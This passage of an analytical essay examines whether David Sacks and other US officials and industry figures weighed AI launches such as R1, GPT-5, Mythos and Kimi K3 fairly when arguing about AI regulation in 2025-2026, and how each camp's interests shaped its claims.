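In January 2026, two months after Opus 4.5 came out, Sacks warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos about public pessimism and "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). His position had not visibly changed, but one conference appearance is weak evidence, and nothing about Opus 4.5 contradicted his view that several companies were competing closely.

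Anthropic's Mythos had more effect. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) calls it the first serious challenge to the White House's approach. In May it alarmed officials enough that they considered reviewing frontier models before release. Trump then weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that the 90 days it allowed for a review was far too long. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) recounts. An administration that ignored all unwelcome evidence about AI's abilities would not have considered the reviews or ordered the cutoff.

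Sacks himself drew much the same conclusion about regulation from every event.

| Event | Sacks's reading | His conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | China is close behind | Trump was right to cancel Biden's order |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No company is pulling away | Fears of AGI and mass job loss are overhyped |
| Mythos, spring 2026 | A long review would slow American companies | Weaken the review |
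| Kimi K3, July 2026 | A Chinese model is at or near the frontier | Don't make companies wait for government approval |
| Calls to slow down, September 2026 | A "panic" in an election season | Companies should make their own products safe |

Sacks's consistent support for light regulation does not necessarily show bias. He distrusts regulators because he expects them to censor, and that concern would apply whatever the models could do. But if that is his reason, the launches are not evidence for his policy, and he should not present them as if they were. A strong Chinese model and a modest American one can both be important evidence for light regulation only if he can describe a launch that would have counted against it.

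In September 2026 he came close to doing so. Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies* quotes a post in which he told AI companies, "I don’t see what you see in the lab", and said he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He still opposed government approval of new models. His caution about claims he can't check is reasonable, but he was less cautious about Kimi K3. One day after its release, he called it "concerning" and warned of losing the race, based on a few leaderboards.

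### What changed the White House's language

The White House took an interest in reviewing models in May 2026 after a launch, but its language grew harsher in September after warnings from people inside the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei and Altman then called on the industry to slow down. Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in a phone call to the *All-In* Summit on 14 September, and wrote that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president. He also compared the warnings to his impeachments (PJ Media, 2026, *Trump Goes After AI Doomers*). Even so, by the following weekend he had announced a new senior post for AI.

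Domestic politics explains this sequence better than any model's scores do. The midterm elections were weeks away, and Trump blamed Democrats for the panic. He also claimed that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. Other Republicans responded differently. Before the election, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrats on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

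In August 2025 Sacks called AGI overhyped. On a podcast released on 7 November 2026, four days after Democrats won Congress, he predicted that they would build a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". He may have been responding to fifteen months of fast progress, as Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* writers did. He could also believe that superintelligence is coming and that people will be able to control it, which would fit his remark to CBS News in September that "these risks can be managed". But he emphasised its power when he was warning about Democrats and called the fear overblown when AI companies were asking for rules. Motivated updating would produce this pattern, but so would choosing his words to persuade an audience without changing his private beliefs.

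### The interests of the other camps

Sacks suspects Anthropic of exaggerating dangers so that regulation will shut out its competitors, and his critics suspect him of playing them down to benefit his friends in the technology industry. These suspicions are reasons to check the evidence more carefully, but they don't show that any claim is false. The same tests apply to Sacks and to everyone else who cited the launches.

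Anthropic's Dario Amodei used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for export controls but left his own forecast unchanged. After GPT-5, his co-founder Jack Clark said on 31 August 2025 that he still thought companies were largely on track to be able to build a powerful AI system by the end of 2026. By then, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months was failing. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Anthropic's worries, was surprised that Clark had not moved the date. Anthropic therefore does little better than Sacks on the test of equal weight in 2025.

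Anthropic's policy proposals are harder to explain by self-interest alone. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's revenue. Axios describes Sacks's response to Kimi K3 as an answer to this proposal. Such rules might keep out smaller rivals, but they would also apply to Anthropic, whose own models the government had just forced offline.

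OpenAI's language about AGI changed in a way that suited its business. In January 2025, Altman was confident about building AGI. In August, when the company was selling a cheap model to a mass audience, he expressed doubts about the term.

Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to China and if governments let companies build data centres freely. During Trump's call to the *All-In* Summit, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called predictions of catastrophe "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race". He was judging the predictions by their effect on the race, which has no bearing on whether they are true. He was speaking off the cuff, and may have better reasons. Transformer also reported that a writer who argued against export controls in the *Wall Street Journal* had not disclosed that his company was an Nvidia partner.

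Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, and venture capital would benefit if he is right that many small companies will share in the profits from AI. Lichtenberg notes that the firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when Sacks began advising the White House. This reduced one conflict of interest, but an investor can still believe in start-ups without owning a stake in any particular one.

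**Safety advocates.** Mowshowitz thought people had overrated R1 and underrated GPT-5, and both judgements supported the export controls he already wanted. The measurements fit both judgements, so his policy preference did not lead him to misjudge the models. The best evidence for his policy came from reports, noted by Transformer, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Chinese-made Huawei chips, run into difficulties and gone back to Nvidia. Those reports are direct evidence that China still needed American chips, and neither launch provided any.

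Some people in this camp clearly gave weight to unwelcome evidence. Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in August 2025, although a short timeline makes his work on preventing AI catastrophe look more urgent. METR, which Sacks calls "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff", also published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down and the finding that none of the AI-written code it reviewed was ready to use. An organisation trying to exaggerate AI's progress would have had little reason to publish either.

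### What officials believe in private

The evidence here is limited to public statements. None of the officials quoted gave a probability of AGI by a stated year before or after a launch, so nobody can calculate how far their views moved. Sacks spoke mostly on his own podcast, on X and to friendly interviewers, where he had strong reasons to sound certain. It is also unclear when he left his White House post. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* gives the date as May 2026, while Freedom Bunker gives it as March.

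Officials may have disagreed more than their public statements showed. Bresnick was sure that national security officials had a more negative view of DeepSeek than Trump did, but he was an outsider and was guessing. Some officials were reportedly considering resigning over the H20 deal, which suggests that they still cared a lot about China's access to chips, whatever they had concluded from GPT-5.

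For R1, the evidence is consistent with officials having judged the model fairly accurately and then used it to defend a decision they had already made. After GPT-5, Sacks mostly repeated an old view, while Krishnan claimed much more than the launch could prove. Going by Kasten's description, the people around them are the most likely to have overreacted, but they left the least evidence. Settling whether officials changed their minds would take dated forecasts or internal memos from before and after each launch, and none have become public.
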